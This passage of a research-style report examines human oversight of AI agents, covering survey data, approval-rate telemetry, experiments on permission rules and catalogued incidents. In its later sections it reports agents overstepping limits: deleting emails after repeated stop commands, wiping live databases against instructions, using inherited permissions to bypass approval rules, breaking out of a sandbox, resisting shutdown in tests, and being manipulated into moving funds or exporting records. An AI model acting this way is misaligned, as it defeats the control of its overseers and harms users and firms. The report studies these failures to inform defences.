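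The study also found that people who thought a task needed close collaboration did not want less of it automated, once the researchers had allowed for factors such as trust. Trust in the AI had by far the strongest link with wanting automation. Preferences also varied by task, averaging 2.4 for travel and 1.5 for mental health on a scale from 0 (automate none of the task) to 4 (automate all of it). People were divided on personal finance, choosing to hand over the whole task in 17 per cent of answers and none of it in 19 per cent.

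These respondents were unusually keen on AI. All had used it, 62 per cent had a positive view of it, and more than half used a language model at least once a day. The researchers recruited some respondents through personal contacts. A single researcher categorised all the written answers, so another might have counted more or fewer requests for oversight.

### Who should answer for harm

Consumer Reports asked who should be most responsible if an agent made a financial decision that harmed the respondent. Only 6 per cent chose the customer. A third (33 per cent) chose the financial company that provided the agent, 6 per cent chose the technology company that built it, and 25 per cent chose whichever of the two was more at fault. Another 14 per cent said it could be either company or the customer, depending on the situation, and 15 per cent were unsure.

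The question was about an agent that had acted "without your specific approval", but approving each action was also one of the most popular safeguards. A bank could reasonably argue that a customer who approved a transfer shares the blame for it. Some respondents may therefore want both reimbursement and a safeguard that would weaken their claim to it. Consumer Reports did not ask who should pay for a mistake that the customer had approved.

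Most participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey instead held the builders of AI primarily accountable, and Forrester found that consumers expect the AI platform to answer for a mistaken purchase. These results need not conflict with the 33 per cent who chose the financial company, because Consumer Reports described that company as the agent's provider. People may be naming the company they think they are dealing with, and in a shopping scenario the most visible provider is often the AI platform.

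Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* reports a poll of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, commissioned by the identity-verification company Sumsub. When asked who should be responsible for an agent's financial mistake, 38 per cent said all parties should share responsibility, 28 per cent chose the company that built the AI, 20 per cent the user and 14 per cent the platform where the transaction happened. The proportion who chose the user is more than three times as large as in the American survey. Culture may explain some of the difference, but the Consumer Reports question also specified that the customer had not given approval.

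The same poll asked what people would do after a costly error, such as a non-refundable hotel booking for the wrong date. Fourteen per cent would stop using the agent, 55 per cent would keep it for tasks that do not involve money, and 31 per cent would carry on as before and treat the mistake as their own. So most people would take away some of the agent's authority, a kind of control that a stop button does not provide.

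Surveys may understate the demand for compensation, because people who assume that they can already complain to an ombudsman have less reason to ask for it. When the FCA asked people what they could do if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong, only 40 per cent knew that they would have no formal route to redress. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 41 per cent believed in at least one protection that does not exist.

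### Workers, and people who did not choose the AI

The surveys so far mostly concern people who can choose whether to use an agent, but employees often can't. Wheeler and colleagues summarise an audit by Shao and colleagues that covered 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with an AI agent. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary.

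That gap has at least two explanations. Workers may know about exceptions and awkward customers that experts overlook, or they may be protecting work they enjoy or need. Both could apply to the workshop's bookkeeper, who knows that the timber supplier rarely changes its bank details and may also want to keep her job. The audit shows how workers would like to divide tasks with an agent, but having a say in that division is different from being allowed to stop an agent their employer has already installed.

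Other people never use the system but have to live with its decisions. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of representative samples of Swiss adults. About 1,500 people answered in early 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and about 1,500 others in the summer of 2023. They chose the way they thought best to make each of seven kinds of decision, including loans, hiring, medical diagnosis and the release of prisoners.

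Averaged over the seven decisions, support for letting AI decide while a human always checks and intervenes if necessary fell from 30 to 26 per cent. Support for leaving AI out entirely rose from 18 to 26 per cent. The most popular arrangement in both years, at just over 40 per cent, was for a human to decide with advice from AI. Fewer than one in ten wanted AI to decide alone.

Most of these systems make a decision about someone, rather than carrying out a series of actions as an agent does, and the answers are now three years old. Baumann and colleagues also cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who offers human oversight as reassurance. A loan applicant cannot override the bank's system and has to rely on an employee to notice an error and care about it. Some people in that position would rather have no AI involved.

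American answers are similar. In the Consumer Reports survey, 77 per cent said people should have the right to opt out of AI decision-making on major financial matters. If an AI error affected them, such as a refused loan, 48 per cent would want review by a human, 47 per cent a clear explanation, 44 per cent correction and 40 per cent compensation. People can only opt out or ask for a review if they know AI is involved, and 92 per cent wanted financial companies to tell them. In a survey by the research firm Gartner (2026), 72 per cent of consumers said generative AI appears in their internet and app use whether they asked for it or not.

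None of these surveys asked about people like the workshop's real timber supplier, who goes unpaid because another firm's agent sent the money elsewhere. The supplier has no account with the agent's provider and no stop button. People will face this situation more often as companies use agents to negotiate, buy and reply to messages.

### How the question changes the answer

Two American surveys about shopping, carried out within about two months of each other, seem to conflict. Gartner asked 322 consumers whether they would let AI make purchase decisions, and the share who were willing peaked at 11 per cent, in categories such as household supplies. PYMNTS Intelligence's *From Assistive to Agentic AI* (2026) found that 69 per cent of 2,299 adults were at least somewhat interested in an agent that handles grocery shopping and meal planning. But people can be somewhat interested in such an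 agent without committing to use one. Gartner's question about letting AI decide is closer to what a shopper would have to accept.

The same problem affects questions about experience. The professional-services firm EY surveyed 18,152 people in 23 countries and territories for *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), and 11 per cent said they let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks without intervention. Consumer Reports found 1 per cent, after telling people not to count things like automatic transfers. EY's sample included countries where people use AI much more than in the United States, but some of its respondents were probably also thinking of ordinary automation.

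EY also reports that seven in ten people agree that human oversight remains essential. That is easy to agree with when oversight appears to have no drawbacks. EY learned more by asking people to choose between an AI that acts alone, one that assists and no AI at all. Thirty-six per cent preferred the AI to act alone when applying discounts at a checkout, but only 14 per cent did for investment decisions.

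Survey questions that name a danger tend to produce worry about it. According to FF News, the payments company Aevi found that 54 per cent of Americans worry that they could not stop or override an AI's decisions about their payments. In the same poll, 53 per cent worried about hacking and 50 per cent about misuse of their financial data. Because the figures are so close, they may partly reflect a general unease about AI and money. Aevi also has a commercial interest in the subject.

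Support for regulation varies even more. Only 23 per cent of Consumer Reports' respondents said that a government regulator would make them more comfortable with financial agents. TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* describes polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, in which 89 per cent supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. The two polls covered different countries and asked different questions. Someone can support having a regulator without being more comfortable letting an agent use her savings.

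Sponsors influence surveys mainly by choosing what to ask. Sumsub sells identity checks, and its poll found that 78 per cent of people would trust agents more if they had a "Verified AI Agent" feature. Consumer Reports sells no such product, but its own standard for AI in consumer finance includes a right to oversee and override what the AI does. Its figures are still useful because they come from the strongest sample of any survey here. The sample comes from NORC, which selects households at random and interviews some people by telephone. By contrast, the Collective Intelligence Project recruits online through Prolific, which in some regions admits participants on a first-come, first-served basis.

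### Override compared with compensation, accuracy and security

How highly people rank human override depends heavily on how many safeguards they can choose. Consumer Reports let people choose as many as they liked, and human override came first. The FCA asked people to rank up to three things that would make them more likely to use AI to manage money. Clear rules protecting them if something went wrong came first, at 32 per cent, followed by a proven record of accuracy, at 30 per cent. Being able to opt out easily or speak to a human came third, at 22 per cent.

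| Question | Control | Compensation or protection | Accuracy | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports: what would make you more comfortable? (any number) | 47%, human override or stop | 44%, full reimbursement | 39%, accuracy testing | Not on the list |
| FCA: what would make you more likely to use it? (up to three) | 22%, opting out or reaching a human | 32%, clear protective rules | 30%, proven record | Not on the list |
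| FCA: what concerns you highly? (each rated separately) | 59%, losing control of money | 67%, being left unprotected | 62%, costly mistakes | 68%, misuse of data; 63%, hacking |

The comparison is imperfect because the two surveys cover different countries, "clear rules" could mean more than a refund, and the FCA's third option combines leaving the service with talking to somebody. But the limit of three choices matters because it forces people to leave some safeguards out. People who can choose every safeguard will include the override, but when limited to three they may prefer an agent that rarely makes mistakes and a guarantee that they won't pay for the ones it does make.

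Security is harder to rank because neither list of safeguards included it. When pollsters did ask about it, it ranked at or near the top. Consumer Reports found that 49 per cent of Americans put stronger data security among their top priorities for financial services in general, more than chose lower costs or better customer service. Hacking and data breaches were the biggest fear in EY's survey, shared by two-thirds of respondents, and an override offers little protection once a thief has copied the data.

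The surveys suggest that many people want to be able to override an agent, about as much as they want reimbursement when they can have both. There is no good evidence that they want it more than compensation, accuracy or security, and the FCA's results suggest that in Britain they may want it less. These priorities make sense for customers who do not expect to watch an agent closely, because an override helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, while a refund also covers mistakes that nobody caught in time.

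A better test would ask people to choose between imaginary agents with different safeguards and prices. Wheeler and colleagues came close by asking what people would pay to have a task automated. The median was $5 a month, but they did not ask how much of that people would pay for a stop button or a promise of refunds for the agent's mistakes.

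## How do people use these controls in practice?

A company that runs an agent can count every approval, refusal and interruption, and so check whether people use the controls they ask for in surveys. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports such counts from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Others come from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls on Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build its model, Claude, into their products. The researchers could not link these calls into sessions, so they might know that an agent sent an email but not what it did next.

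Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they used Claude to classify it, for instance by whether a person seemed to be involved in a tool call and whether the action could be undone. Anthropic was therefore studying its own product with its own model, although the researchers checked some of the classifications against internal data.

### Less approval, more interruption

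When these figures were collected, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

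Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one when prompted and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. The workshop's bookkeeper might approve every payment in her first week with the agent, and after six months watch the list of payments and press stop when one looks odd.

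It is also possible that experienced users check less. Auto-approve removes the chance to refuse each action in advance, and four more interruptions per hundred turns may not make up for that. Users could easily watch a typical turn, which lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns (the top 0.1 per cent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

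Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. These users were paying attention, but mostly to get the work done. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the figures do not show how many.

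Both trends are averages over everyone with a given amount of experience, so the users who auto-approve may not be the ones who interrupt. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. Anthropic adds that these users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release.

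Among Anthropic's own staff, however, interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions could mean that the agent improved or that staff became less attentive. The rising success rate supports the first explanation, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

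The agent sometimes stops itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of its stops), and only 11 per cent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic concedes that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments. An agent will not ask about the false timber invoice if it sees nothing strange in it.

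### How many actions involve a person

The API data cover many kinds of business, though nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering.

| What Claude judged from each tool call | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| The agent had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A human was in the loop in some way | 73% |
| A human was involved, simplest tasks only | 87% |
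| A human was involved, most complex tasks only | 67% |
| The action was irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

"In the loop in some way" is a much looser standard than "in the loop" in the strict sense. When the researchers checked Claude's answers, those that found no human involvement were nearly always correct, but some that found involvement were wrong. The researchers therefore treat the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. However, some customers may have people review the work later, outside Anthropic's view, which would make the true share of reviewed actions higher.

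The 0.8 per cent is a share of tool calls, not jobs, so the share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much higher. If each job took 125 calls and ended with one irreversible action, irreversible actions would make up 0.8 per cent of calls, but every job would contain one. The workshop's agent reads many emails and orders for each payment it makes. The overall figures also don't show whether a person was involved in the irreversible calls, which could all belong to the 27 per cent with no apparent human involvement.

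Human involvement also falls as tasks become more complex, from 87 to 67 per cent. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks. Anthropic, which sells a product that mandatory approval would slow down, concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The usage data show that people abandon step-by-step approval when they are allowed to, but they do not show that people lose nothing by doing so.

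### What a 93 per cent acceptance rate means

Articles about approval prompts often report that users accept 93 per cent of them. Resilient Cyber's newsletter *The Human in the Loop Illusion* presents this figure alongside the February study, but it comes from a separate engineering article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which mentions it in half a sentence. In another article, Anthropic says the figure comes from telemetry, the usage data that the software sends back, and adds that people pay less attention to each prompt the more of them they see. By August 2026 the rate was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

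An acceptance rate alone cannot show whether people are reading the prompts. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 prompts ask for something harmful. A careful bookkeeper who refuses exactly those 30 has the same 97 per cent acceptance rate as a careless one who refuses 30 at random and stops about one harmful action. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent could mean that people were clicking faster, but the agent may also have made fewer harmful requests, or its users may have changed.

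The rate also covers only the prompts that people still see. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about running commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Users cannot refuse actions that go ahead without a prompt, so they let through more than 97 per cent of all actions.

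Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action, so they don't approve everything out of habit. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve the smaller requests without much thought, though it accepts that most of these are probably safe and routine. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a different one, so a rejected plan was not necessarily dangerous.

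Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second model checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. Step-by-step approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. Later figures on auto-approve will therefore reflect the company's default as well as users' preferences. Anthropic defended the change partly by citing an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their approval requests. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, agreed that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but wanted more independent confirmation that auto mode resists malicious instructions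 hidden in what an agent reads.

### Rules written in advance

Users can write rules in advance instead of answering a prompt each time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two alternatives in a preregistered experiment. The participants were US residents who did not work in the software industry. Of the 121 who finished, 113 met the criteria for analysis.

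Each participant supervised a simulated agent through the same scripted day of emails, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The agent proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven went beyond what the user had requested, which Yan calls overreach. They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

One group approved or refused all 18 actions. In a second group, a model had already allowed eight harmless actions, and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven overreach actions. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

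People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for those who had to approve each action and 54 per cent for those helped by the model. The difference between the rules and approval groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the rules and model groups was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Few of the overreach actions resulted from the rules themselves. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants had personally approved the other 133.

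| Overreach action | Approved when every action needed approval | Approved when a model handled eight others | Approved when the user's rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
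| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The last column needs care because anyone who had chosen "never" did not see a prompt, so the people who remained may have been more permissive to begin with. This difference cannot explain the whole result, because the group blocked less overreach even when the automatic refusals are included. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, since participants with rules spent about nine seconds on each prompt and those who approved everything spent about eight.

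Fewer prompts did not make people stricter. The group helped by the model had 10 prompts instead of 18 and still approved slightly more of the overreach. However, the session lasted about 11 minutes, which may be too short for anyone to tire of prompts.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since many travellers would be glad to have their flight confirmed. But Yan had asked participants beforehand how they would want an agent to handle such actions. People in the rules group were later prompted 56 times to approve an action for which they had answered "never", and they approved it 24 times.

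Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to it. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision, though it feels cautious. All the actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything legitimate, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known this in advance, so keeping their options open was reasonable. The workshop's owner, by contrast, knows that paying an account nobody has checked is almost never urgent, so she can forbid it outright instead of having the agent ask.

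Rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the time saved was too small to be reliable after counting the time spent setting up the rules. All three groups felt about equally in control, although one let through noticeably more.

No real money or data was at risk, and the four categories were broad. A rule about payments to new recipients might have worked better than one about spending in general. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment ended. Without them, the group has only 16 members and the gap from approving everything widens to 25 percentage points.

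### Regret after a successful task

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates worked with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. They used it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days and check which version of an assignment to submit. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales.

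The students trusted the agent least with the email task, rating their trust at 3.10 on average, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, although the task was to draft and send one. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it.

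Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases like this, where the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but is sorry that it acted without permission. A milder form appeared when the agent saved a schedule as a file without mentioning it. The schedule was useful, but eight students were surprised to find the file.

The researchers classed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, yet students were happy for the agent to do it without asking. The researchers suggest that people care less about the stakes than about whether an action is irreversible and visible to others. But the tasks differed in other ways too. The agent only identified the right assignment and left the student to submit it. Students also rated the email as less successful than any other task, so poorer work may explain part of the lower trust. The sample was small, and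 nobody in it had used OpenClaw or anything similar before.

People can want to be asked even if they usually say yes. A student who approves nineteen emails out of twenty may still value the chance to change a sentence in the twentieth, or to know that an email is about to be sent. But some of Yan's participants, when asked, approved actions they had earlier said they would never allow, so asking alone does not ensure that people refuse such actions.

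Before language models could act, researchers had already noticed that people like having even a little control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid people to make forecasts, such as how well students would do in a standardised test, and let them choose whether to use a statistical model that was imperfect but usually better than they were. People chose the model much more often if they could adjust its forecasts. Tight limits on the adjustments hardly reduced its appeal, so people seemed to want some control, but not necessarily a lot. Those who could adjust the forecasts also forecast better, because they used the model more.

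That makes a modest override seem worthwhile, but the stakes in the experiments were low. A cap on adjustments limited how much a person could worsen a good forecast, and an error cost a participant some bonus money. An agent's user may have to accept or refuse a whole payment. The experiments also explain why a company might add an override mainly to encourage people to use its agent, which could work even if the override rarely prevented a mistake.

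### What businesses do

Businesses decide how much human review to keep for the agents that affect their employees and customers. Most evidence about these choices comes from surveys by technology news sites and companies that sell AI products, and the results vary widely.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, regularly asks companies whether they let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share of companies that allow this or expect to within a year fell from 75 per cent in July 2026 to 56 per cent in August. The share that expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent. These figures exclude companies that do not use autonomous agents.

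The 56 per cent includes 24 per cent who were still building systems that would allow unreviewed changes. The other 32 per cent already allowed them, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes.

The samples are small too. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked for companies that use autonomous agents. Renascence's digest of the July results gives a total of 108. If both had been random samples of about a hundred companies, the fall of 19 points would have a margin of error of about 13. They were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the real uncertainty is greater. August's respondents also included more people with the final say on buying AI, but the figure fell within that group too, from 88 to 61 per cent.

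The July figure may have been unusually high. In an earlier round of 157 companies, described in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), the proportion was two-thirds. According to Renascence's digest of the July survey, companies whose agents had already failed in front of customers were moving faster to remove human oversight, but the overall figures a month later suggested a shift in the opposite direction. Some companies probably became more cautious in August, but the surveys cannot show how many or why.

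The companies had reason to be cautious. In August, 61 per cent of respondents whose companies test agents before release said that at least one AI product had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers during the previous year. Many more companies expected to keep people in the loop, but the share naming human review as the area of reliability spending that would grow most barely changed, from 31 per cent in July to 30 per cent in August.

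PYMNTS (2026) found an even larger swing in the opposite direction. Between August and November 2025, the proportion of chief product officers at large companies who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3 to 63.3 per cent. Companies rarely change their practices that quickly, so the drop may largely reflect different respondents or a different interpretation of "meaningful" autonomy.

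How willing companies seem to let agents act alone can depend on how a survey words the question. Redmond Channel Partner's *Enterprise AI Agents Move into Production* (2026) reports a survey by the cloud consultancy Caylent in which 98 per cent of business leaders would let agents make changes to live systems on their own under specific conditions. Respondents could imagine whatever conditions they liked, so only the 2 per cent who ruled it out under any safeguards had to say no. Fortune (2025) reports a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 leaders from July 2025 in which only 6 per cent fully trusted agents to run core business processes alone, and 43 per cent trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. The two findings are compatible, since a manager could easily allow changes under certain conditions without fully trusting agents. Caylent helps companies build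 such systems, and the Harvard survey's sponsors, Workato and Amazon Web Services, sell automation and cloud computing.

Many companies also withdraw agents or reduce their role after trying them. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey by Sinch, which sells customer-messaging services, in which 74 per cent of large companies had done so. "Rolled back" here does not mean undoing a particular action. Even so, 62 per cent had agents in use and 98 per cent were increasing their spending on AI.

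## What makes a stop or an undo work technically?

A stop works only if it reaches the software carrying out an action before the action takes effect. An action that has taken effect can be undone only if what the undo depends on still exists, such as a saved copy or a bank willing to return the money. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two incidents from 2026 in which these conditions were not met.

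In one incident, a director of AI alignment at Meta saw the open-source agent OpenClaw begin deleting emails in bulk from her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on. She had to get to her computer to end the program, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

In the other incident, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine job in a test environment at a company called PocketOS. It used an access token, a digital key, for the company's hosting service. The token was meant for managing domain names, but it could also be used to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's main database and the backups stored with it.

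The Meta director noticed the problem in time but had no stop that worked from where she was. At PocketOS, a working stop button would not have helped, because nobody could have reacted in nine seconds. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the loss, and backups that the token could not access would have made it reversible.

### What went wrong in 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues classified failures like these in a study published in November 2026. They searched two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, records labelled "agentic" and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the original news reports and discarded 255, mostly because the system was not an agent.

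Two of the researchers then took 200 incidents at random, noted what had gone wrong between the system and the people around it, and grouped similar failures. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, they had 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could involve several. They classified a fifth of the incidents independently and agreed closely.

Six of the 12 bear directly on whether people can stop or undo what an agent does. In the table, "low autonomy" means a person took part in each of the system's actions. "High autonomy" means the system took the lead while the person delegated, approved or observed.

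| Kind of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| People cannot easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has further effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| People see the failure but too late to prevent its effects | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempted stop or handover does not restore human control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
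| People cannot undo the action or get an adequate remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |

Systems did more than the user had asked in 261 incidents, making this the most common kind of failure in the whole study. The remaining five kinds concern unclear roles, unclear sources of information, behaviour that drifts over time, permissions that outlast their purpose, and unhealthy dependence on the system.

Of the 60 cases in which people saw the failure too late, 54 were at high autonomy. Those 54 are about a fifth of the 242 high-autonomy incidents, compared with about 1 per cent of the 453 at low autonomy. This makes sense, since an agent that works alone can finish several actions before anyone looks. But Wang and colleagues warn against using their counts to measure how often each failure happens, because the databases over-represent severe cases, consumer products and English-language stories. The high-autonomy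 incidents also tend to be more recent, so some of the difference may come from changes in the technology or in what journalists report.

The sample also includes chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bing Chat, under a broad definition of an agent. Many of these only produced text, so the high-autonomy incidents are the better guide to systems that take actions. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which implies the search missed roughly 230 in all. None of the 23 needed a new category.

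What people can stop or undo depends heavily on the agent's setup, not only on the model. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. With no means of paying, the same model would have given him a list of options.

### Limits, plans and confirmation

Limits on an agent's permissions hold only if software outside the model enforces them. In July 2025 a company founder told Replit's coding agent not to change anything, and it deleted his live database anyway. The database would have rejected the command if the agent's account had lacked permission to delete.

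Enforced limits fail when an agent has wider access than anyone realises, as with the PocketOS token, or when it uses a person's access. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated part of the system, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. An agent with its own, narrower account could not have used the engineer's permissions.

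How easily an agent can be controlled also depends on the type of tool it uses. An agent that works with a mouse and keyboard can use almost any program, but one wrong click may confirm something destructive. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a typed command is often easier to log, but a single command can do far more damage than a single click. A purpose-built payment tool is easier to control than either, because the bank can check who is making the request, whether the account is on an approved list and whether the amount is within the limit.

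Developers can also confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes should not affect live systems. This works only while the isolation holds. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to the code-sharing site GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up. Feng and colleagues found that many agent products show users that a sandbox is in place, but not whether it is still intact.

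A plan preview lets a person object before the agent starts. It needs to match what the agent will do. Feng and colleagues note that too little detail undermines oversight and too much overwhelms people. Plans also go out of date. If the workshop's agent lists ten invoices at nine o'clock and the owner pays one herself at ten, the agent could pay it again at eleven unless it checks first.

A preview can also leave out instructions that arrive later or from somebody else. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an attacker got into the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent and tricked the agent into moving funds. Nobody saw the waiting instructions until about $106,200 had left the account.

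To let a person confirm individual steps, the harness must hold each action until she answers, and then carry out only the exact action she approved. Suppose the bookkeeper approves "€8,400 to the timber supplier" and the agent looks up the account number only when it pays. Anyone who changes the supplier's details in the meantime can redirect the money. The approval should therefore apply to a specific account and amount, and lapse if either changes.

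Wang and colleagues identify four ways an approval step can fail. The agent can skip it, the step can be missing for the one operation that matters, the agent can inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve, or the person can approve out of habit. At a financial-services firm, somebody got an agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. The system had no approval step for the export and logged it only after the data had gone.

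Answering every prompt carefully may not be enough on a long job. OpenAI notes that when an agent runs for hours or days, checking single actions no longer shows where it is heading. The bookkeeper might approve twenty small payments to a new supplier, each reasonable, without noticing that the total is more than the firm has ever paid anyone.

### Pausing, taking over and withdrawing access

A pause button must be able to reach the running program without depending on the model's cooperation. The Meta director could send the agent instructions from her phone, but she needed her computer to end the program. In other incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, people regained control through an administrator or, when a smart speaker was blasting music in an empty flat, through police officers who unplugged it. Perez notes that some models have resisted shutdown in tests. This is another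 reason to place the stop outside the model.

An agent can also stop too readily. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An identity check would have prevented this, but such checks can also lock out the person best placed to help. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat and the only person at home is a child without an account. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone nearby pause an agent, but require proof of identity for deleting its files, changing its instructions or starting it again.

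In a takeover, a person continues the agent's work, so pausing the agent is not enough. She needs to know which steps the agent has finished, and the agent must not keep acting while she works. When she hands the task back, the agent needs to see what she changed, or it may repeat or undo her work. Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* against treating a takeover button as proof that anyone has effective control.

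Some agents have a "watch mode", in which the user must directly supervise the agent while it is on a sensitive site, such as a bank's. This keeps the user close enough to take over, but Feng and colleagues point out that the user may still be distracted. Buyers may also struggle to find out in advance which controls an agent has. Perez cites a review of 30 agents, which found that most developers disclose almost nothing about oversight or stop features.

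A more forceful way to stop an agent is to withdraw its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use accounts. Perez explains that this works even on an uncooperative model, because the harness needs those credentials to carry out the model's requests.

Cutting off an agent's access requires someone to know every credential it holds and be able to cancel each one separately. If the workshop's agent logs in to the bank as the bookkeeper, blocking it also locks her out, just when she needs to see what it has paid. Cancelling access may not take effect everywhere, either. Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning stored material from more than 20,000 collections of code on GitHub after their owners had made them private.

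### Why the activity can outlast the model

Stopping the model prevents new decisions, but earlier decisions may still be taking effect. A request already sent to the bank will normally go through. A job the agent scheduled for tomorrow will still run, because a separate program starts it. A subagent, another agent that the first one gave part of the task, may continue until someone stops it too. An outside company that has received an order will process it because it doesn't know the customer stopped the agent.

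A program that managed network faults at an Australian telecommunications firm repeatedly sent technicians out by mistake and kept doing so while staff tried to stop it. Ending the program could not call back the technicians who had already left.

Perez argues that a clean stop must deal with each scheduled task and each instruction already sent. There may be no single company that can do this. The developer can cut off the model and the workshop can close its bank connection, but a cloud company might control the computer running a subagent.

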